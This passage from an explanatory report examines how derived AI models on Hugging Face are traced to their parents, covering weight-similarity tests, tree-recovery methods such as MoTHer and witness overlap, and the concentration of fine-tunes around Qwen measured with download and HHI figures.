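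The text of the model cards showed the same pattern, as did two other measures of similarity. However, training software writes many of the cards. About 30% of derived models have cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and these phrases appear only on cards for fine-tunes and adapters. Two siblings trained with the same software can have nearly identical cards whatever their makers did, while the company that made the parent probably wrote its card by hand. A fairer comparison would first remove the parent tags and the template text.

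None of this shows whether siblings' weights are closer to each other than to their parent's. If the parent's weights are θ, the siblings' weights are θ + Δ₁ and θ + Δ₂. When the two changes are equally large, the siblings are closer to each other than to the parent only if the angle between Δ₁ and Δ₂ is less than 60 degrees. Horwitz and colleagues point out that siblings do end up closer when a developer trains the same parent several times with slightly different settings and uploads every result. There is no reason to expect this of a medical fine-tune and a poetry fine-tune made by unrelated developers.

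A child's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, some 5,000 characters shorter. Large base models often list many languages, while their children usually list one or a few, most often English. Of the models that state any language, over 75% include English and 4.4% include Chinese, the second most common. Laufer and colleagues infer strong demand for English-language products. That may be true, but uploaders choose which languages to declare, and a fine-tune of a multilingual model may still write good French even if its card mentions only English.

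Other labels shift in a consistent direction too. Licences tend to become more permissive, and the task label changes on 23% of links. Of those task changes, 95% follow a single ordering, from feature extraction through text generation to classification.

### Filling in the missing links

Horwitz and colleagues used regularities in the recorded graph to guess missing parents. Their method starts from the distance between two models' weights, which they estimate from just 100 neurons per model to save computing. Distance has no direction, and the nearest model is often a sibling or a copy, so they add several rules:

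- Parents are older than their children. This held for 99.73% of recorded pairs, so the method works through the models in order of upload and looks for each model's parent among the earlier ones.
- Quantized models and exact duplicates have no children. Otherwise a copy would be as plausible a parent as the original, since the two have almost the same weights.
- Closely spaced models form either a "snake" or a "fan". A snake is a series of saves from one training run, each the child of the one before. A fan is a set of siblings trained from one parent with different settings. In a snake, models uploaded close together in time also have similar weights, so a strong correlation between the two leads the method to link each model to its nearest predecessor. In a fan, it picks the oldest of the near neighbours.
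- Merges keep the parents that their cards list, because the method cannot work these out from weights.

The method was tested on three families with known links, using a tenth of each family for setup. It found the right parent for 79% of the remaining models in the Qwen2.5-0.5B family, 80% in the Llama-3.2-1B family and 85% in the Stable Diffusion 2 family. Always choosing the model with the most children as the parent was right in 15%, 25% and 37% of cases, respectively. Without the rule about quantized models, accuracy in the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%.

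That rule can also cause large errors. Even if 99.41% of quantized models have no children, the few exceptions can have thousands. Unsloth's 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, for example, had over 2,000 recorded children. A method that allows quantized models no children would assign all of them to some other model, most likely Meta's original. The Hub also gives every model uploaded before March 2022 the same creation date, so dates can't show which of those models came first. And because the rules and their tests are both based on documented families, accuracy on the undocumented majority may be lower.

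Missing labels can distort the graph's apparent shape even when the links between models are recorded. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models, more than half of which had no label for how they were derived. They trained a classifier to predict the operation from the model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. Derived models often drop general settings, such as `temperature`, and add specific ones, such as those for quantization. With the predicted labels, the number of chains whose operations they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788. Fine-tuning became the most common pattern, at 57%, and many merges that had seemed isolated turned out to belong to longer sequences. Some of the new patterns will be prediction errors, but the under-reporting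 of fine-tuning is too large to dismiss.

Another 2026 project, *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), combines this sort of recovery with a three-dimensional map of 908,449 models that users can explore.

### Predicting a model's scores from its relatives

If children inherit their parents' abilities, the graph should help predict how well an untested model will perform. Horwitz and colleagues tried this on the Mistral-7B family, in which only 300 of about 17,500 models had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They predicted each score by averaging the scores of the five nearest scored models in the graph. The predictions were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored the graph.

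Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, ran a larger test with 2,934 models and about 21,000 questions from a public leaderboard. Their main method gives each model u a list of numbers m_u and each question i a list x_i. It estimates the chance of a correct answer by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the results and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training fits the lists to known answers, and an added penalty keeps related models close together:

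penalty = ½ Σ A_uv ‖m_u − m_v‖²

A_uv is 1 if one of the two models derives directly from the other and 0 otherwise. A new model with no test results therefore gets a list close to those of its parents. A simpler method averages the results of a model's relatives. The baseline was a neural network that used a model's size, architecture and type instead of its ancestry.

| Correlation between predicted and actual scores | 18 test models from the Qwen2.5-7B family | 200 test models of all kinds |
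|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Average of relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Size, architecture and type | 0.460 | 0.256 |

The Qwen experiment used 143 models, but only 18 of them for the final test. With so few, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the lead over the baseline could be partly luck. The 143 models are also an unusual sample because 81 of them are merges, a far higher share than on the Hub as a whole.

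The test on 200 models is stronger evidence. Averaging the relatives' results, which uses only ancestry and past scores, did about twice as well as the baseline in that test. It did worse than the baseline within the Qwen family, probably because models with the same recent ancestors all get similar predictions. It is less clear how much the penalty contributes to the main method. Tamura and colleagues varied its strength by a factor of a million, and accuracy barely changed. They interpret this as robustness, but accuracy would also stay stable if most of the benefit came from other parts of the method.

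Some abilities follow the parent more closely than others. In the Qwen family, the average score of a model's relatives had a correlation of 0.612 with its actual score on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and 0.433 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the correlation was only 0.175. Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following a great deal and specialised knowledge less. This is plausible, since a fairly short round of training can change how a model responds to requests, while most of its knowledge comes from pre-training. In the broader test, however, the correlations were 0.373 on IFEval and 0.379 on MuSR, so the contrast between those two may be specific to the Qwen family.

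## How much do derived models concentrate on a few base models?

Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, has more recorded derivatives than any other family on Hugging Face, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which derivatives one counts. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives of the major language models started from Qwen models. Among all recorded derivatives of the 20 leading organisations' models, Qwen's share is about a third, and Google's models have more full fine-tunes than Qwen's.

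### The newest counts

More than 170,000 models derive from Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). This Chinese news article reports on Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face's latest overview of the Hub, published on 30 November 2026.

In the previous edition, from August, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and Google had 82,506, according to the passage that Constellation Research quotes. Qwen's figure was 2.6 times Meta's and 4.7 times that of Meta's Llama family alone, which implies roughly 58,000 derivatives for Meta, including roughly 32,000 for Llama.

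The two editions are consistent with each other. Developers published 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, the total of 151,448 at the end of July would pass 170,000 between late October and mid-November.

Those 200 or so declared Qwen derivatives a day made up only 7% or 8% of the growth in public models on the Hub. The total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million over the same seven months, or about 2,500 a day, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the August edition. Most models on the Hub name no parent, so any percentage for Qwen depends on whether those models are counted.

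### Why Alibaba's own total is higher

In an August statement, Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's figure for the same month (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). The article gives no counting method.

A looser definition could account for most of the gap. Hugging Face's early 2026 review, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, lists 113,000 models that name Qwen as their base and over 200,000 repositories that carry a Qwen tag. If the same ratio held in August, about 268,000 repositories had the tag. Alibaba also publishes Qwen on its own hub, ModelScope, and may include derivatives there. Alibaba's download figures suggest that it counts other sites, since it claimed over 3 billion downloads in six months, while Hugging Face's August edition listed 2.045 billion.

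Counting tags gives the higher number partly because it includes some real derivatives that the stricter count misses. The Hub derives some tags from a model's configuration file, so a fine-tune can carry a Qwen tag even if its uploader left the `base_model` field empty. But the tag count also includes Alibaba's own releases and models that only reuse Qwen's architecture, so the true number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face probably lies between the two.

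### Shares of new derivatives

Because totals build up over years, they are slow to show a change of leader. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) instead examines which models developers chose each month. It covers about 1,500 mainline language models released since ChatGPT and identifies their derivatives through the `base_model` tag. It counts only derivatives with more than five lifetime downloads. It also excludes re-uploads in GGUF and MLX, two file formats for running models on personal computers, because popular small models have so many of them.

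Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share was 25% in November 2023, peaked at 44% in August 2024, shortly after the release of Llama 3.1, and then fell to 11%. Before Meta's peak, the French company Mistral led. European models' share fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% two years later. Moving an existing project to another base can be difficult, but developers starting new projects have changed their usual choice twice in about two years.

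Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 69%, which leaves about 1% for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and every other Chinese developer combined.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) combines such shares into one measure of concentration. It is the sum of the squared shares, so it equals 1 if one organisation has everything and is close to 0 if many small ones divide the total. For February 2026, Qwen and Meta alone give

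0.69² + 0.11² = 0.476 + 0.012 ≈ 0.49

If a single organisation had all of the other 20%, the sum of squared shares would rise by 0.2² = 0.04, to 0.53. If thousands of small developers shared it, the sum would hardly change. Lambert and Brand put Google at about 10% in this period, so the actual value was probably close to 0.50, the same as for two organisations with half each. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

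Concentration was lower when Meta led. Its 44% share in August 2024 contributes 0.19 to the sum of squared shares. No other organisation had a larger share, so the sum was at most 0.44² + 0.44² + 0.12² = 0.40.

The February 2026 figure may be unusually high, though, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's base level at 40% or more from May 2025 onwards, with Meta and Google at about 10% each and everyone else lower. If Qwen's share were exactly 40%, the HHI would be between 0.18 and 0.22, which is still high by the standard of the merger guidelines but less than half the February value.

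### Adapters and full fine-tunes

*The ATOM Report* covers only language models and puts all kinds of derivative together. A table on Hugging Face covers models of every kind and separates adapters, fine-tunes and quantizations for the 20 organisations with the most derivatives. It has no date, but at 180 to 210 new models a day, Qwen's total of 134,553 would place it in the spring of 2026. Four of the five largest entries and Meta's second one are:

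| Entry | All derivatives | Adapters | Full fine-tunes | Quantizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 211 |
| Meta | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 |
| Facebook (Meta's older account) | 14,116 | 1,624 | 12,056 | 431 |

Adapters make up 70% of Qwen's derivatives and 97% of those of Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image generators. Qwen has 28,908 full fine-tunes, fewer than Google or Meta. Google has 32,433, or 35,682 with its T5 models, which are listed as a separate entry, and Meta has 33,112 across its two entries. With these entries combined and adapters excluded, the three companies have almost the same number of derivatives: 40,233 for Qwen, 39,127 for Google and 38,085 for Meta.

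Whether to include adapters depends on the purpose of the count. They are a good guide to how much a family is depended on, because an adapter cannot run without its base model. But they say little about how much work has gone into the family, since an adapter takes much less computing power to train than a full fine-tune of the same model, and one hobbyist can easily publish dozens. The age of a family also matters. Google and Meta have published popular models on the Hub for much longer than Alibaba, so a running total, unlike a monthly share, favours them.

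Qwen accounts for 32% of the derivatives in the table. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for the 20 entries is 0.16, or 0.17 if Google's two entries are combined and Meta's two are combined. That is roughly the value for six organisations with equal shares. Including the many smaller organisations outside the top 20 would lower the index.

The table has obvious faults. Its column for merges is zero for every organisation, although Wei and colleagues found 14,455 merges on the Hub in February 2026. The other columns add up to the totals, so the merges are probably missing or in a column called "Other", which holds 5,958 models. Unsloth, the account that republishes well-known models, does not appear, even though Hugging Face's August edition ranks it third, so the table's makers must have treated republished copies differently. These faults don't affect the comparison between adapters and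 fine-tunes much, but they make the table a poor source on merging.

### Spam and automated uploads

Anyone can create a repository on the Hub, so a few people can distort a count of repositories. Lambert and Brand's monthly shares have an outlier in June 2024, which they attribute mostly to spam that got past their five-download filter. They also say that Qwen became the main choice of base model in June, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's peak in August. Their other account, that Qwen's rise began with the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, is more convincing.

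Automated uploading has since become common. In September 2026, about one in seven new repositories on the Hub, including datasets and applications as well as models, came from software that identifies itself as an AI agent, according to 凤凰网. If an agent tries 50 training settings and uploads every result, the base model gains 50 derivatives from one person's decision to use it. Older kinds of automation have the same effect. The Hugging Face table lists 3,176 fine-tunes of just five models from a company called Gensyn, but only one adapter and six quantizations. This imbalance looks more like the result of a single automated programme than of thousands of independent choices.

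Most uploaded models get very little use, whoever made them. In the August data, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories had 99.2% of all downloads. A threshold of five downloads therefore removes only the least-used models. Longpre and colleagues used a threshold of 200, which reduced the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but kept 97.6% of downloads.

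### Counting downloads instead

Weighting each derivative by its downloads removes most of the effect of unused uploads. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) does this for language models, following each model's recorded parents up to the root and crediting the downloads to the root's developer. On this measure, Qwen had 7% of downloads in July 2024, 29% in September 2025 and 51% in September 2026. Meta had 4.6% in September 2026; its monthly downloads had fallen by only 19% over the previous year, from 50.7 million to 40.8 million, but total downloads had grown 2.8-fold. AI systems write The Stochastic Parrot, so its exact figures need some caution. The overall picture agrees with Lambert and Brand, who counted 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February 2026 and 71.2 million for the next eight organisations combined.

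Download counts have problems too. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated tests. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose testing system automatically downloads OPT-125M, a small Meta model that few people use. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads on the Hub, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Much of Qwen's lead comes from small models. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about the same as all models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

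The most downloaded models are also old. None of the top 25 in the first seven months of 2026 came out that year, and 13 dated from 2022. One of the Hub's most downloaded models is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines. It had 1.55 billion downloads in those seven months but only 5,156 likes.

Longpre and colleagues tried to correct for this. They counted one download per user per day, and for most comparisons they ignored downloads made more than a year after the model's release. They also credited downloads of derivatives to the developer of the base model when they traced market shares over time.

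Downloads on the Hub were concentrated before late 2022. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of them, mostly for models that classify text and images or convert them into numbers for search, and the 100 leading developers had over 90%. The paper puts the 2021 HHI, the sum of squared download shares, at about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers. The two figures may be swapped, because combining developers' shares by country before squaring them cannot lower the HHI.

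The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 changed this. Diffusion models like it rose from under 1% of downloads to 20% within a year, and hobbyists and online groups published many variants. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues saw signs of a new consolidation around DeepSeek and Qwen, in data ending that August. For language models, Lambert and Brand's later figures confirm the consolidation around Qwen, but much less so around DeepSeek.

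### Developers who repackage other people's models

Many people who use a well-known model download it from someone other than the company that made it. Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune or repackage base models for particular programs, or train adapters for particular artistic styles. They ranked accounts by downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, crediting each download to the account that uploaded the files. lmstudio-community came first, with 16.4% of downloads. It publishes copies ready for LM Studio, a desktop program for running language models. DeepSeek followed with 9.6%, then comfy, which repackages image and video models for the program ComfyUI, with 5.4%, and Qwen's official account with 4.6%.

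The Hub is not concentrated when measured by uploader. The ten leading accounts contribute 0.046 to the HHI and all the others can add at most 0.01, so the total is about 0.05, equivalent to some 20 accounts of equal size. Models on the Hub could still rely heavily on a few base models, because a file uploaded by lmstudio-community contains weights that DeepSeek, Alibaba or another developer trained.

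The share of downloads credited to a model family that are of other accounts' copies varies widely. In September 2026, it was 70% for Mistral, 38% for Qwen and 8% for OpenAI, according to The Stochastic Parrot. Developers' release habits explain part of the difference. Few of the ten largest families come with official GGUF files, so other people make them. GGUF versions of Qwen are downloaded about 39.6 million times a month, nearly twice as often as those of Google's Gemma and more than five times as often as those of Llama. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of repositories declaring the GGUF format grew by 464%, while the number of models on the Hub grew by 21.5%.

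Intermediaries also complicate the counts of derivatives. If a developer trains an adapter on Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and names that copy as the parent, the adapter counts toward Unsloth in a tally of direct children but toward Alibaba in a tally by root. Unsloth's third place suggests that Hugging Face counts direct children. In that case, 151,448 is too low as a count of the models that contain Qwen's weights, and the totals for Google and Meta are probably too low as well. Lambert and Brand's method can also miss derivatives because it requires the named parent to be on their list of mainline models, so a child of a republished copy is left out unless the copy is on the list too.

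### American models made from Chinese ones

Most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations published between January and July 2026 were versions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's report on Hugging Face's August edition. These versions were fine-tunes, quantizations, conversions to other file formats and adaptations to particular hardware.

Few American developers trained a model of that size from scratch in those months. The examples in the account are Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling (952 billion weights), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series (up to 561 billion), and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. In five of the seven months, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion weights. The largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion.

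The count of American models made from Chinese ones is weaker evidence of dependence than it first appears. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new models in 2026, far more than any other organisation, and many of these were existing models optimised for their own chips. AMD uploaded many converted copies of very large models but no original model of that size. If AMD publishes five versions of one Chinese model, the count rises by five, although AMD has only made the model run well on its hardware and could do the same for any other model. A company that sells a fine-tune as its own product depends much more on the base model. A separate count of fine-tunes would be more informative than the combined figure.

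The balance may also have changed since July. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model with about 30 billion weights, on 10 August, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, of similar size, a day later. By the end of November, Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million downloads and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million. At that size, they compete with Qwen's mid-sized models rather than with the largest Chinese ones.

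### Private fine-tunes, closed models and actual use

All these counts depend on what people publish. A company that downloads Llama once and fine-tunes it for a hundred internal tasks adds one download and no derivatives. Cloud providers can also serve any number of customers from their own copy of a model. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems and add that Hugging Face's data excludes traffic through other hubs, such as ModelScope.

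OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models, so the Hub has no record of how those models derive from one another or of the versions customers fine-tune through the companies' services. A company can also build a closed product on an open base model without outsiders knowing. Qwen's 69% therefore covers only public adaptation of open language models, and its share of all the fine-tuning that companies do is unknown.

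The best public evidence on actual use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to models from many companies. Lambert and Brand used its data to calculate each company's share of the text processed by open models. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi had 27.2%, although Xiaomi has almost no share of derivatives. Meta's share had fallen from 37.4% a year earlier to zero, partly because OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter data because the service has a limited range of models and users, and its usage is skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere.

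Lambert and Brand argue that all the available measures of use correlate strongly with downloads. This is true for countries but not for individual companies. Chinese models had 72.7% of the text on OpenRouter in January 2026 and 70% of new derivatives a month later. But most people rent access to DeepSeek's main models because they have hundreds of billions of weights, while many Qwen models are small enough to fine-tune on a single machine.

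## Can a model's parent be identified by examining the model itself?

Researchers can usually identify a model's parent if the weights are available and the parent is among the models examined. Comparing weights shows almost without error whether two models share an ancestor. Working out which came first is harder, and reconstructing a whole family is harder still. Researchers can name the right base model in most cases from a model's answers alone, but the family trees they recover that way are much less reliable.

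A test of relatedness can only show whether two models are related. Identifying the parent also requires knowing which model was derived from the other, and because most measures of similarity are symmetric, this takes further evidence. A full reconstruction must also assign parents across all the models without creating loops.

The methods also differ in the access they need. White-box methods read the weights, so they work for any downloadable model. Gray-box methods need only the probability that a model assigns to a given text, which some commercial services report. Black-box methods need only the text a model generates.

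### Why relatives have similar weights

Pre-training moves a model's weights far from their random starting values. Fine-tuning usually involves far less data, so the change in the weights, Δ, is small compared with the weights θ themselves. Fine-tuning also mostly preserves the order of the neurons. Models pre-trained separately have their neurons in unrelated orders, so their weights end up far apart even if they learned from the same text.

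Bin Adil and Aamir compare two models by treating each one's weights as a long list of numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between the lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Fine-tunes of a shared base typically score 0.99 or more with each other.

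The tool modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, so it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-weight model instead of all 15 gigabytes. In a test comparing 15 models of documented parentage with eight candidate bases, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was a candidate, and it raised no false alarms among the other 107 model-candidate pairs. The test was small, however, and the publishers of these models were not trying to hide their parentage. When the evidence is ambiguous, the tool does not name a parent. For example, a fine-tune of Mistral-7B can match versions 0.1 and 0.3 equally well, and the tool then reports a tie.

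### Testing whether two models are related

A high cosine similarity is persuasive, but it has no error rate. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate one in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They test the hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. If they did, the order of the neurons in one model is unrelated to the order in the other, so shuffling one model's neurons should not systematically change how similar the two models are. Suppose an auditor makes 99 shuffled copies of one model. If the two models are independent, the original has a 1 in 100 chance of being more similar to the other model than all the copies are. This holds for any training data, provided the training procedure treats all neurons in a layer alike.

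Getting a much smaller probability this way would take a huge number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other. In related models, neuron 1 tends to pair with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on, while in independent models the pairing is random. A standard formula for rank correlations converts how closely the pairing follows this order into a probability.

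They applied the tests to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The shortcut identified all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the related models was Llemma, which was trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

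Similar training does not produce false matches. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At four points during training, their tests gave probabilities between 0.03 and 0.93, as expected for unrelated models. Under this definition, a distilled model is also independent of its teacher, consistent with the rule that only copied weights count as derivation.

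Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, checked that point directly. Their method starts from a pair of neighbouring weight matrices, one leading into a layer of hidden neurons (W_in) and one leading out of it (W_out), and multiplies them:

M = W_out × W_in

The order of the hidden neurons does not affect M. In the two-neuron network described earlier, the incoming and outgoing weights are both (1, −1), and the product is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. Swapping the neurons changes both lists to (−1, 1), but the product is still 2.

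M cannot be used as it stands, because in nearly all modern networks training pushes it towards a multiple of the identity matrix, the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. Unrelated models therefore have this part in common. Thakur and Khoury subtract it and compare what remains:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here I is the identity matrix, d is its number of rows, and tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries. The final score is the cosine between the two models' remainders at each layer, averaged across layers.

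Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair on two benchmarks, one with 52 pairs of very small networks and the other with 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights. Among the language models, the lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, for a copy with 70% of its weights set to zero, while distilled models averaged 0.002. Distillation made the models' outputs match their teachers' more often but left no trace of ancestry in the weights.

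The perfect result is less impressive because an ordinary cosine between the weights also separated both benchmarks perfectly. The new score has an advantage only when someone has rearranged the weights. The language-model test also used only three independently trained starting models. In a check on public models, Llama 2 7B's chat version scored 0.995 against the base model, the chat model Vicuna scored 0.996 and the programming model CodeLlama scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models with the same architecture scored 0.0004 or less. CodeLlama's low score shows that heavy further training can move a model far from its base, but it is still hundreds of times higher than the unrelated models' scores.

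### From distances to a family tree

If parents and children have the most similar weights, one can try to reconstruct a tree by joining the closest models. A toy family shows what this can and cannot recover. Each model has only two weights, so it is a point on a plane:

- R, the base model, is at (0, 0).
- A, a fine-tune of R, is at (3, 0).
- B, a fine-tune of A, is at (3, 1).
- C, another fine-tune of R, is at (0, −2).

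The distances are 1 for A–B, 2 for R–C, 3 for R–A, 3.16 for R–B, 3.61 for A–C and 4.24 for B–C. The shortest set of links that connects all four models is A–B, R–C and R–A, with a total length of 6, and these are the true links.

However, the distances do not show that R is the root. If B were the root, the same links would make B the parent of A, A the parent of R, and R the parent of C. Any of the four models could be the root, so the distances fit four histories equally well.

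A missing model causes a worse error. If A's developer never published it, the shortest links are R–C and R–B, and B appears to be a direct child of R. Nothing in the reconstruction shows that a generation is missing. As with a model card that names a grandparent as the parent, an auditor would still reach the right base model but could not trace a flaw to A.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, add a clue about direction. Their method, MoTHer, calculates the kurtosis of the weights in each layer, a measure of how many extreme values there are:

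kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

Here w is a weight and μ is the average weight. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher if there are more outliers. In their experiments, it rose almost steadily during pre-training and fell almost steadily during fine-tuning, so a fine-tune should have a lower kurtosis than its parent. Of the four statistics they compared, only kurtosis changed consistently in one direction during each stage. Their suggested explanation, which is only an intuition, is that broad data requires a more diverse set of weights than a narrow task does.

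MoTHer adds a penalty to every possible arrow that points from lower to higher kurtosis. In the toy family, the penalty is 0.85, which is 0.3 times the average distance. If R has the highest kurtosis and B the lowest, the tree rooted at R has no penalties and a total weight of 6. Rooting the tree at A or C reverses one arrow and raises the total to 6.85, while rooting it at B reverses two and raises it to 7.70. The method picks the tree with the lowest total, so R becomes the root. But if C's kurtosis were higher than R's, the method would pick C instead.

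A large family has too many possible trees to list, so MoTHer uses the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm to find the tree with the lowest total score. With R as the root, the algorithm first selects the lowest-scoring incoming arrow for every other model. For B that is the arrow from A, which scores 1. For A it is the arrow from B, which scores 1.85 including the penalty. A and B can't be each other's parents, so the algorithm treats the pair as a single point and finds the arrow from outside that adds least to the total. Replacing B→A with R→A adds 1.15, while replacing A→B with R→B adds 2.16. The algorithm therefore selects R→A and keeps A→B, which gives the true tree.

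For models fine-tuned with adapters, the rank of the weight difference is a more precise measure than distance. Adding a rank-8 adapter to a base model changes each layer's weights by a matrix of rank at most 8, while two models made this way from the same base can differ by a matrix of rank up to 16. In a collection of models with adapters of various ranks, MoTHer recovered every link when it used rank and 78% of them when it used ordinary distance.

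Horwitz and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers they had trained themselves, in collections of 105 models descended from five unrelated bases. It found 94% of links for fully fine-tuned models and 96% for adapters of a single rank. For a mixture of adapted and fully fine-tuned models, they report 83% in their table but 90% in their text. In a deeper tree of 121 models, the method found 79% of links. Random guessing would find about 5%. Setting 90% of the weights to zero lowered accuracy by only four percentage points.

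These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. Every intermediate model was present, and the method was given the number of families. The user must also specify whether each model came from broad training or specialised fine-tuning, because the kurtosis rule reverses between the two. The early versions of Stable Diffusion were the only family tested that other people had made. Each version was a better general-purpose model than the last, so the team reversed the rule. The method then got all but one of the links right, placing version 1.4 below version 1.3 instead of beside it. Labelling the same models as ordinary fine-tunes would have led to the wrong rule. The later Model Atlas instead used upload dates to decide which model in a linked pair was the parent.

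### Using a third model to find the direction

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometry of three related models to determine which is the parent. The directions from a parent to two of its children are usually unrelated, but the directions from one child to the parent and to the other child are roughly the same, because the path to a sibling leads back towards the parent.

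In the toy family, suppose an auditor knows that R and A are parent and child, but not which is which, and uses C as the third model, or witness. From R, the directions to A and C are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From A, the directions to R and C are 34 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.83. The method chooses R as the parent because it has the lower cosine.

Li and colleagues also derive the condition under which this works. Let ρ be the cosine between the changes that lead from the parent to the child and from the parent to the witness. Let λ be the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The rule gives the right answer when

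ρ < λ / 2

The condition holds easily with C as the witness, since ρ is 0 and λ is 1.5, but it fails with B. Because B descends from A, the two lie in almost the same direction from R. Here ρ is 0.95 and λ/2 is 0.47, and the rule would wrongly identify A as the parent of R. An auditor who doesn't know the family tree may not know which witnesses are safe to use.

In tests on 176 language models from 16 families, the method got the direction right in 95.3% of decisions. A variant that compares only the main patterns in each change identified the base model in all 16 families. Both did better than kurtosis. But each family consisted of a base and models listed as its fine-tunes, so most of the witnesses were probably siblings, which favours the method. The reference answers also came from Hugging Face's metadata, which contains errors. Distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was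 harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Recovering the ingredients of a merge

MoTHer assigns every model one parent, so it cannot correctly describe a merged model, which has more than one. Horwitz and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to find both parents of a merge. They took three unrelated image models, averaged each pair, and fine-tuned each average five times. All 15 models had clearly higher cosine similarity to their two true parents than to the third candidate. The test was easy because there were only three candidates.

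Bin Adil and Aamir estimate how much of each parent a merged model contains. Merging is mostly addition, so their tool searches for the mixture of candidate parents that best reproduces the merged weights. It first subtracts the base model's weights and fits the remaining differences, called task vectors, which tend to point in different directions. Fitting the raw weights does not work, because fine-tunes of one base are nearly identical and many different mixtures fit almost equally well.

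In the earlier merging example, the base is (1, 2), the two fine-tunes are (2, 2) and (1, 4), and the merge is (2, 4). Subtracting the base from each gives task vectors of (1, 0) and (0, 2) for the fine-tunes and a difference of (1, 2) for the merge. The only combination of the task vectors that gives (1, 2) is their sum, so the developer must have added both in full.

On a published merge with a public recipe, the tool estimated the proportions to within 0.011. On another, whose proportions varied by layer, its estimates followed the published curve with a correlation of 0.999.

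The tool can find only the parent models that someone proposes as candidates. It also has trouble telling some merges from ordinary fine-tunes, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little by chance. On a scale where an exact merge scores about 1, a plain fine-tune can score 0.25 and a merge with further training about 0.4. The tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above, which leaves little room for error on either side.

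### Using probabilities when the weights are hidden

Ogawa and colleagues developed TRACE, a gray-box method that relies on how fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to the examples it was trained on. Part of that increase remains after further fine-tuning on other data, so a child model carries traces of its ancestors' training data as well as its own.

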